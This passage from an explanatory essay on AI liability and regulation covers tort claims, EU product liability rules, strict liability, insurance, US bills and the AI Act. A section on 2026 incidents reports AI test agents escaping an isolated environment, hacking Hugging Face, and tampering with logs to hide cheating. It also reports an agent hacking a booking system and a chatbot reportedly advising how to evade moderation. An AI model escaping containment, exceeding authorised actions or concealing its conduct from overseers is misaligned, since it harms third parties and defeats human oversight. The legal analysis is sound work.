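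OpenAI's position is strong if it was only a company that happened to learn of a danger. A therapist has professional training, knows the patient and sees few enough patients to think about each, whereas ChatGPT has more than a billion users, many of them known to OpenAI only by an email address. But trained staff reviewed this account and discussed whether to call the police, so the number of users is a weaker excuse here than it would be for an account nobody had read.

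The claimants can avoid the comparison with therapists if they show that ChatGPT made the attack more likely. A company that adds to a danger owes the ordinary duty of care, unlike a bystander. According to IT之家, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told the attacker how to avoid OpenAI's moderation and how to make a 3D-printed gun. OpenAI accuses the claimants of quoting selectively. According to its figures, as given in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

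Those numbers could help either side. They suggest that the trained refusals often worked, but they don't show what the model wrote when it did answer. A user who was refused 1,800 times also gave the company many warning signs.

To prove causation, the claimants would still have to show that a report to the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented an attack the following February, or that ChatGPT's answers contributed to it. OpenAI says that the attacker complained about the newer model, announced a switch to another company's AI and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. If this is accurate, it weakens the argument that ChatGPT was important in the final months, but not the argument that a police report would have prevented the attack.

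If the claimants won because staff had read the chats, developers would have a reason not to read them, as the Korean lawyer's column warned. A ruling based on what the model contributed would not create that incentive.

### The new EU rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, settling a question American courts are arguing about. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, though a substantially modified product can count as new. National courts will apply the rules through each country's own legislation.

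A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. They can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, a claimant may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. This lower standard could matter a lot in cases about models whose behaviour even their developers can't fully explain.

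The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Only individuals can claim. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, or discrimination or invasion of privacy by themselves. Contracts can't exclude or cap this liability towards the injured person.

#### Control after the sale

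Under the old rules, a maker could usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after it released the product. The new rules treat a maker that can still supply updates as remaining in control of the software, so it can be liable for a defect that an update introduces or that a missing security update leaves unfixed.

A developer that hosts its own model clearly controls it, since it can change the model for everyone at once. A developer that supplies a separate copy to a customer can probably be liable for failing to offer a necessary update, but the directive's introductory text excuses a manufacturer when the owner doesn't install an update that would have kept the product safe. Published weights are harder to classify, because the developer can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Someone who substantially modifies a model outside the developer's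 control and supplies it to others becomes the manufacturer of the modified version.

#### Other people's acts

A maker's liability does not shrink because a third party also contributed to the harm. If a hacker injures a patient by exploiting a security hole in an insulin pump, the pump's maker can owe the patient full compensation. This rule is stricter than the American approach to intervening crimes, but it only helps a claimant who has found a defect. A model that writes a clear, polite email on request is not defective, because it works as people are entitled to expect, whatever someone then does with the email.

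#### Open-source software

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product that it sells, the company is liable for the defects, not the volunteers who wrote the software. The exception more clearly protects a university group that shares a small model than a large company that publishes weights to attract paying customers. Courts will have to decide when giving away a model is a commercial activity. Software whose licence bans many uses may also not count as "free and open-source".

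The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The EU withdrew it in 2025. Victims whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive, including most victims of fraud, still depend on each country's ordinary law.

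### Three cases

#### A fraudster's email

In the earlier animal shelter example, an acquaintance of the volunteer changes the account number in the fundraising email and sends it to two thousand people. A donor who loses $500 sues the developer.

In the United States, a negligence claim would probably fail on nearly every element. The loss is purely financial, no reasonable precaution would have caught an honest request, and the fraud was a deliberate act by someone the developer had never dealt with. A product liability claim fails because the email was not defective, and a secondary liability claim fails because the developer knew nothing about the fraud. The EU directive doesn't cover the loss either, since it excludes lost money.

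The result could change if the fraudster had used the app directly and the shelter had reported the account to the developer, with copies of the emails, three weeks before the donor paid. The developer would then have known about the specific fraud and could easily have closed the account. *Cox* suggests that continuing to serve the account would still not make the developer an accomplice, if courts apply the same approach to fraud. A negligence claim would be more realistic, although the donor would still have to overcome the rule on financial loss.

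#### A deployer's faulty medical tool

A software company builds a dosing assistant on a developer's model and sells it to hospitals. A drug requires 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A patient weighs 154 pounds (70 kilograms), but the tool reads the weight as 154 kilograms and recommends 770 milligrams instead of 350. A busy doctor approves the dose, and the patient's kidneys fail.

The patient has a much better case than the donor because the injury is physical and nobody meant any harm. The natural defendants are the software company and the hospital. The company chose the task and should have tested for mixed-up units. The doctor's mistake probably doesn't break the chain of causation, because the designer of such a tool should expect hurried approval.

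Whether the developer is liable depends on what caused the mistake. If the software company's own code dropped the unit before sending the number to the model, the model did not cause the mistake. If the model received "154 lb" and ignored the unit, the model may be a defective component. In an American court, it would also matter whether the developer's engineers had helped build the tool, as Garcia alleged about Google. The developer's usage policy requires a qualified person to review medical recommendations, which would help the developer show reasonable care, but less so if it knew that customers ignored the policy.

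In the EU, the software company would be strictly liable as the manufacturer if the tool was defective, and the developer would also be liable if the model was a defective component. The patient could then claim full compensation from either company. As a component maker, the developer would have a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished tool, so each company would have a reason to blame the other.

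#### A user harmed by the chatbot's own advice

In one current suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In another, a Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). These are allegations too, and the chats may contain warnings that the complaints leave out.

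In this case, no crime comes between the output and the injury. The user's decision to follow the advice may reduce the compensation, but following it is the most foreseeable thing a user could do with medical advice. Foreseeability and the type of damage therefore favour the claimant. The main dispute in an American court would be whether the claim concerns a defective design or just bad information. The claimant can argue that a chatbot which asks about a patient's dose and then writes an individual schedule works more like a chart than a mushroom guide. The developer can argue that the harmful part was still words, which *Garcia* left outside product liability. A negligence claim would remain available, subject to the First Amendment.

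In *VI v Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The article said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed it had a toxic reaction. The introductory text of the EU's new product liability directive similarly excludes information from the definition of a product, but the directive covers the software that produces the information. A court could therefore treat a dangerous schedule from a model as bad information, like the horseradish tip, or as evidence that the software is unsafe. The second reading seems better when the software keeps making the same kind of mistake, because a model's error, unlike a slip in one newspaper article, may recur for every patient who asks.

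## Strict liability, safe harbours and insurance

Under existing American law, people harmed by a model's user usually have to prove that the developer was careless or that its product was defective, and many can't. Strict liability would make a developer pay for certain harms however careful it had been. A safe harbour would protect a developer from lawsuits as long as it met a set standard. Compulsory insurance would ensure that someone had the money to pay victims.

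### Who has a reason to prevent the harm?

An example with invented numbers shows the economic reasoning behind these proposals. A developer could add a precaution that costs $600,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million harm from 2% to 1%. The precaution would prevent an average of $1 million of harm a year, so it is worth the cost. But a developer that considers only its own finances will compare the cost with the money it would save, which depends on who pays for the harm.

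| Who is liable | Average yearly saving to whoever is liable | Does the developer have a reason to pay $600,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user, who has $50,000 | $500 | No |
| The developer, for the whole loss | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| The developer, which can pay out at most $30 million | $300,000 | No |

In the last case, the developer would go bankrupt and the victims would bear the other $70 million. The precaution would cost the developer more than it saved unless the developer had at least $60 million in assets.

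In theory, negligence law could solve this, because a court that understood the figures would find a developer careless for omitting the precaution. That developer would expect to pay 2% of $100 million, or $2 million a year, while one that took the precaution would owe nothing even if the harm occurred. Negligence would work better than strict liability for the developer with only $30 million, which would break even by spending $600,000 to avoid an expected $600,000 in damages.

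But this works only if the court notices that the precaution is missing. If courts noticed in a quarter of cases, even a rich developer would expect to pay only $500,000 a year for leaving it out, and would save money. A victim's lawyer can point to a filter that competitors use, but would find it much harder to show that the developer should have spent another six months on an unproven training method, especially when the company holds most of the evidence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. But Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), which quotes him, adds that norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to identify the missing precaution, and the developer, which knows the model best, has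 a reason to look for it.

### Tigers, dynamite and AI models

Strict liability already applies to some dangerous things. In many places, the owner of a tiger must pay if the animal hurts someone, even if the owner took steps to prevent it (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*). American courts treat blasting with dynamite similarly, as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. The doctrine goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The English courts held that someone who keeps a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the damage its escape causes.

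Under the modern American test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI creates a risk to computer systems that no amount of care can fully remove, because guardrails for such complex AI are bound to be imperfect. He suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect the full amount from either. Judges and juries would then not have to interpret the latest research to decide what reasonable care was.

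Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, made a more detailed case in his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced models reliably safe, so a developer could take every precaution a court would recognise and still expose other people to a serious risk.

Both parts of the legal test cause difficulties. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to injuries and property damage, not to financial loss or stolen data. In Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), the business law professor Deven Desai discusses the requirement that the activity not be in common use. Chatbot use is common, but Desai thinks lawyers would have a stronger case against a runaway model that most people can't access.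 A court could also define the activity narrowly, for example as testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model.

Calo doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts consider AI socially useful. If he is right, legislatures would have to impose it. Porcaro points out that state legislatures could act without waiting for Congress, because tort law is mostly state law.

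### How the 2026 break-ins changed the debate

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Chris Painter, president of the research group METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter also testified that the agents spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on the test, partly by interfering with logs, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, according to Reuters reporting cited by Porcaro. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the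 systems of three organisations during tests.

These incidents made liability a practical problem for Congress, partly because hacking law did not seem to cover them. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an autonomous agent did the hacking. The Act generally requires intent, and the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains that an agent may have no malicious purpose and simply pursue its task by methods nobody authorised. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." His warning fits criminal law better than civil law, because a company that runs a badly secured test can still be liable for negligence.

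Strict liability is much easier to apply to the break-ins than to misuse. No outsider had asked for the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI couldn't blame a criminal customer. It had chosen the test, built the environment and run the agents itself, which made it the user as well as the developer. The comparison with the reservoir in *Rylands* is also close, because something dangerous escaped from the company keeping it.

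An email that a model writes for a fraudster doesn't escape in this sense, because the developer meant the output to reach the user. English law has also long excused the keeper of a dangerous thing when a stranger deliberately causes the harm. In *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), somebody blocked a basin on an upper floor and left the tap running, and the building's occupier was not liable for the flood below. Someone could therefore consistently support strict liability for a developer's failed tests while opposing it for crimes committed by the developer's customers.

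Axios reported that a man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user gave the instruction but presumably didn't expect a hack, and the developer couldn't have known about the class. The case for making the developer pay is fairly good, because it had more influence than the user over which methods the agent would try.

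An attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, was ordinary misuse. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told senators that an AI system had directed the attacker towards the utility's control network and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, a precaution that cost almost nothing and that no developer could have taken for it.

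State officials and a non-profit acted without waiting for new legislation. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group didn't seek damages, but asked for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

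### Liability politics in Washington

People who agree on little else about AI support liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, consider existing liability laws more effective than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October his new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but specified no penalties.

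This position relies on existing law, which may not do what Bessent wants. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it was unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports liability but objects to some advocates using it as an argument against regulation. His objection seems right, since a company can be both liable for an accident and subject to rules meant to prevent it.

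At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican Josh Hawley argued for new legislation. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, a fair description of strict liability. But his own bill, written with the Democrat Chris Murphy, doesn't go that far. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking statute in two ways:

- An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.
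- A developer would face the same if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had failed to add reasonable safeguards.

Both rules depend on fault. A developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under the bill, but a court would still have to decide whether the safeguards were reasonable.

Liu reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, went further and asked the senators for strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he also suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute when an agent commits a cyberattack. A week later, Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, published a draft of her CLAIM Act, which comes closer to strict liability. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026)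 reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc adds that it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin had already proposed the AI LEAD Act in 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* says the act would classify AI systems as products, which would settle the dispute about whether a chatbot is one, and let people bring product liability claims under federal law. The bill itself, the US Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), also has a part on "unconscionable" limits on liability, which could affect the caps in developers' terms. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a page by the law firm Leake & Andersson, notes that the bill would override state laws only where they conflict with it.

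| Proposal | What it would do | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (Lummis) | Shield developers that publish design specifications | Introduced in June 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Create a federal product liability claim | Introduced in September 2025 and sent to the Judiciary Committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Have a federal agency write standards for agents | Sponsors were introducing it on 3 September 2026 |
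| Florida proposal (Uthmeier) | Make companies that control AI systems criminally liable | Announced on 8 September 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Impose fault-based liability for hacking | Announced around 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Make developers liable despite reasonable care | Published as a draft on 7 October 2026 |

News reports differ on whether Senators Hawley and Murphy have introduced their bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to. The Florida proposal comes from the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier. According to Forkast, it would apply to companies with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings.

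Republicans are also divided over Hawley's position. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the other Republicans at the hearing emphasised competition with China. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding", but a victim can't sue over a promise that is only morally binding.

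### Safe harbours

Developers worry that juries will judge their precautions with hindsight. With a safe harbour, they know in advance what they have to do to be protected. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A company that follows a recognised security framework can use its compliance as a defence when people sue over stolen data.

In June 2025 the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a safe harbour for AI developers. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability In Certain Uses* (2025), it would protect them from certain civil suits if they published their models' design specifications. The bill was written for professionals such as doctors and lawyers who use AI in their work. A doctor who knows a model's weaknesses can check its advice more carefully, so disclosure may prevent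 some mistakes. Disclosure would do little against deliberate misuse, because a fraudster's victim has no chance to read the specifications.

A safe harbour protects the public only as well as the standard developers must meet to qualify for it. If the standard includes the $600,000 precaution, the developer in the example has a strong reason to buy it, and no court has to discover later that it was missing. A standard that omits the precaution removes any legal reason to buy it, however rich the developer is and however well its engineers understand the danger. Developers also have an interest in keeping the standard cheap to meet.

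AI standards can also become outdated within months. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards and best practices for securing agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Lawmakers could attach a safe harbour to such standards. A safer version would only presume that a compliant developer had been careful, and a victim could rebut that presumption by showing that the developer knew of a danger the standard didn't address. Developers would have less certainty, but they would keep looking for problems.

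### Compulsory insurance

Many countries require drivers to have insurance because a careless driver may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. The same reasoning applies to the developer with only $30 million. Suppose the law required it to buy $100 million of cover. Ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, the premium would be about $2 million a year without the precaution and $1 million with it. The $1 million discount would exceed the $600,000 cost of the precaution.

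An insurer can offer a discount for a precaution only if it can check that the precaution is in place. If it can't, it will charge every developer the same, and insurance could make things worse, because a developer with full cover has even less to lose from a disaster than an uninsured one. Insurers would therefore need access to developers' tests and logs, somewhat like a regulator. They would also have to set prices with little claims history and allow for many losses at once, since a flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers in the same week, whereas car accidents mostly happen one at a time.

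The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, the operators' liability ends and Congress decides what to do. This guarantees victims a lot of money, but the limit means that operators don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

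Weil favours compulsory insurance for AI. For harms too large for anyone to insure, he proposes that courts award extra damages after smaller failures that could have been much worse. In the example, suppose that the same weakness causes ten $1 million failures for every $100 million disaster, and that the precaution halves the number of both. A court could add $7 million to the award for each small failure. Over ten failures this comes to $70 million, which equals the part of a disaster that the developer couldn't pay. The precaution would then save the developer $1.1 million a year on average, so the developer would have a reason to buy it.

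A court would have to estimate how close a small failure came to causing a catastrophe, and experts' estimates may differ by a factor of a thousand. The US Supreme Court has also held that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation will be constitutional. The award in the example is seven times the compensation, but a failure that could have caused a trillion-dollar disaster might require a much larger multiple.

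### Objections to making developers pay

Developers object that they can't control what users do. This is most convincing for harmless-looking outputs like the animal shelter's email, where strict liability would mostly make the developer an insurer of its customers' victims and raise prices for everyone. Strict liability for dangerous activities covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, so a tiger's owner isn't strictly liable to a visitor who trips over the sleeping animal. A rule for models with dangerous hacking skills could likewise cover attacks on hospitals and leave out emails like the shelter's. Developers have some control over such attacks because they decide who gets access to the models. The Institute for Law & AI argues that liability can't deter people who already know they are breaking the law, and that developers and some deployers have the most control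 over whether powerful systems reach them.

Strict liability would probably hurt open release, because a developer that gives its weights away can't charge users enough to cover the risks they create. Kahn's article lists this among the main drawbacks of strict liability. Supporters can reply that a dangerous model should be more expensive to release if nobody can recall it. Setting a minimum level of capability for liability would exempt most university projects, and a developer wouldn't be liable if the attacker could have done the same damage with another public model. But a strict American rule could leave open release to foreign companies that American courts have trouble reaching.

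Critics also worry that large companies would gain, because they can afford insurance and lawyers. Kahn's article also warns that AI companies might move into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for a deployer's mistakes may prefer to run the medical or banking product itself. But the difference in assets alone favours the poorer developer. In the example, strict liability gives the rich developer a reason to spend $600,000 on the precaution and leaves the poor one free to skip it. Compulsory insurance would remove the poor developer's advantage, but it would also create the burden on small companies that critics fear. Basing the requirement on a model's capabilities would spare start-ups with modest models, but not a small company with a very dangerous one.

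Even under strict liability, a victim must prove that the model caused the harm. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to understand how an AI system works. For example, if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the circumstances. This reasoning works well when the AI system itself causes the accident, but much less well when a hacker used several models and a search engine and wrote some of the code by hand. Causation can be hard to trace even in a developer's own tests, since OpenAI took nearly a week to recognise its own agents in the break-ins. A law could require developers to keep secure logs and presume causation against those that don't, but this wouldn't help with models that run on other people's computers.

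The most basic objection to liability is that it takes effect only after somebody has been hurt. Supporters of liability reply that the threat of paying changes what companies do beforehand, and the wealthy developer in the example does buy the precaution. Courts can sometimes also order a company to stop a dangerous practice, the remedy sought in the suit over Hugging Face. But the threat works only on a company that expects victims to trace the harm to it, expects to survive long enough to pay, and estimates the danger correctly. A developer that wrongly believes the yearly chance of disaster is one in a million will skip the precaution under any liability rule.

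## Laws that regulate the use and laws that regulate the model

A regulator can order a precaution before anyone is harmed, even from a developer that wrongly thinks a disaster is almost impossible. Lawmakers who want to require such precautions have to decide whom to regulate. They can punish the person who commits a harmful act, set rules for the deployer that gives a model a particular job, or put duties on the model's developer.

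The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act applies in the same way whether the image was made with a leading company's model, a downloaded model or ordinary photo-editing software, and it puts no duties on whoever made the tool.

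The EU's AI Act regulates applications. It bans some, such as an employer using AI to infer workers' emotions for anything other than medical or safety reasons. It classes others as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants or scoring people's credit. A bank that uses a high-risk system to score loan applicants will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, and keep its logs. The same model can therefore be subject to heavy regulation when it ranks job candidates but almost none when it summarises a meeting.

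The Act also has a chapter on general-purpose models, which regulates developers regardless of what their customers do. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's researchers, explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

### An EU ban that makes guardrails compulsory

In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images from its Grok tool appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission had to use the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, rather than the AI Act. In July the EU added a ban to the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

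The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A company may not sell a system intended for this. It also may not sell an ordinary image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the company lacks reasonable safeguards against this. The company must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material.

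The law's introductory text lists safeguards a company could use, including cleaned training data, trained refusals, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. These are most of the guardrails that developers already use voluntarily. A company that has none of them now risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

This approach suits sexual images, which a developer can refuse to generate with little loss of legitimate use. A similar ban on systems that foreseeably write fraudulent emails would cover every language model. What the ban requires also depends on how much control the company keeps over the system. The introductory text says corrections must be reasonable given how the company released the system, and mentions open-source releases. A developer that can't change the copies people have downloaded will probably have to put most of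 its safeguards in place before release.

### What the EU asks about uses the developer doesn't control

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the basic duty of a general-purpose model's developer is to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information required, including the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, its licence and usage policy, its number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer can still protect trade secrets. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this duty.

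The usage policy therefore has to reach the company that builds the product, but the Act doesn't make the policy binding on that company's customers.

Further duties will apply when somebody turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. A bank that starts using a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants, for example, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must do the testing and paperwork this involves. Under the amended Article 25 of the Act, the chatbot's original provider must give the bank documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing.

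The original provider can avoid this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in a usage policy can therefore release the provider from a legal duty, but it does not stop the bank. This gives providers an incentive to forbid risky uses on paper rather than help customers carry them out safely, which takes much more work. A bank that ignored the prohibition would know less about the system's weaknesses than one that had permission.

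Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it. The amended text exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. A developer that publishes its model's weights seems unable to sign agreements with companies it doesn't know are using the model, unless the licence counts as a written agreement.

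The Act places heavier duties on developers of the most capable models. They must test the models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security that can spread at scale through the companies and products that use a model.

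Most of the relevant developers have signed an official code of practice that requires them to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The first three largely concern misuse, so developers have to consider what strangers might do with their models. The shelter fraud falls outside all four because a fraud by one dishonest acquaintance with a mailing list is too small.

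### Which EU rules apply in December 2026

The July amendments postponed some duties and left others alone.

| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as inferring emotions at work | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Developers | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
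| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The rules on high-risk uses, which were central to the original proposal, therefore do not apply yet. They were due to cover hiring and credit from August 2026. One reason for the delay is that companies need technical standards to show that they comply, and the European Parliament briefing reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first of these standards came out only in October 2026. For now, the EU regulates model developers more fully than it regulates the banks and employers that use their models.

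Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though it prefers to start with technical discussions. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, but the AI Office also supervises many systems that a developer builds on its own model. A developer that builds a chatbot on its own model may therefore answer to a different regulator than a bank that builds on the same model.

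The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that the Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. This could matter because these companies are well placed to notice missing or incorrect documentation.

In October the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission had sent only requests for information, but was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because they happened during tests and the Act exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes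 models used only for research before they go on the market. These cases are about the developers' own conduct, so they will show little about how the Commission treats misuse by customers.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states regulate the developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

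SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Giving information that is already public doesn't count. This exclusion is a simple version of the marginal risk test that researchers proposed for open models.

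Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. As in California, they will have to publish safety frameworks, but they will have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation.

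Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework, which someone reading the published version can't do. But because the developer writes the framework, it also determines how demanding the audit is.

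None of these laws gives a developer new power over its customers, such as a right to read their logs or inspect their premises. The laws can make a developer use the control it already has. If its published framework commits it to filtering requests about pathogens, for example, a regulator can penalise it for failing to do so. But a published framework doesn't create control where the developer has none, as with Claude on the US Department of War's systems. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

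### The argument for regulating only uses

Many software developers think that lawmakers should leave models alone. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning school fast.ai, made the argument in April 2024 about SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor later vetoed. In the passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2024), it runs roughly as follows:

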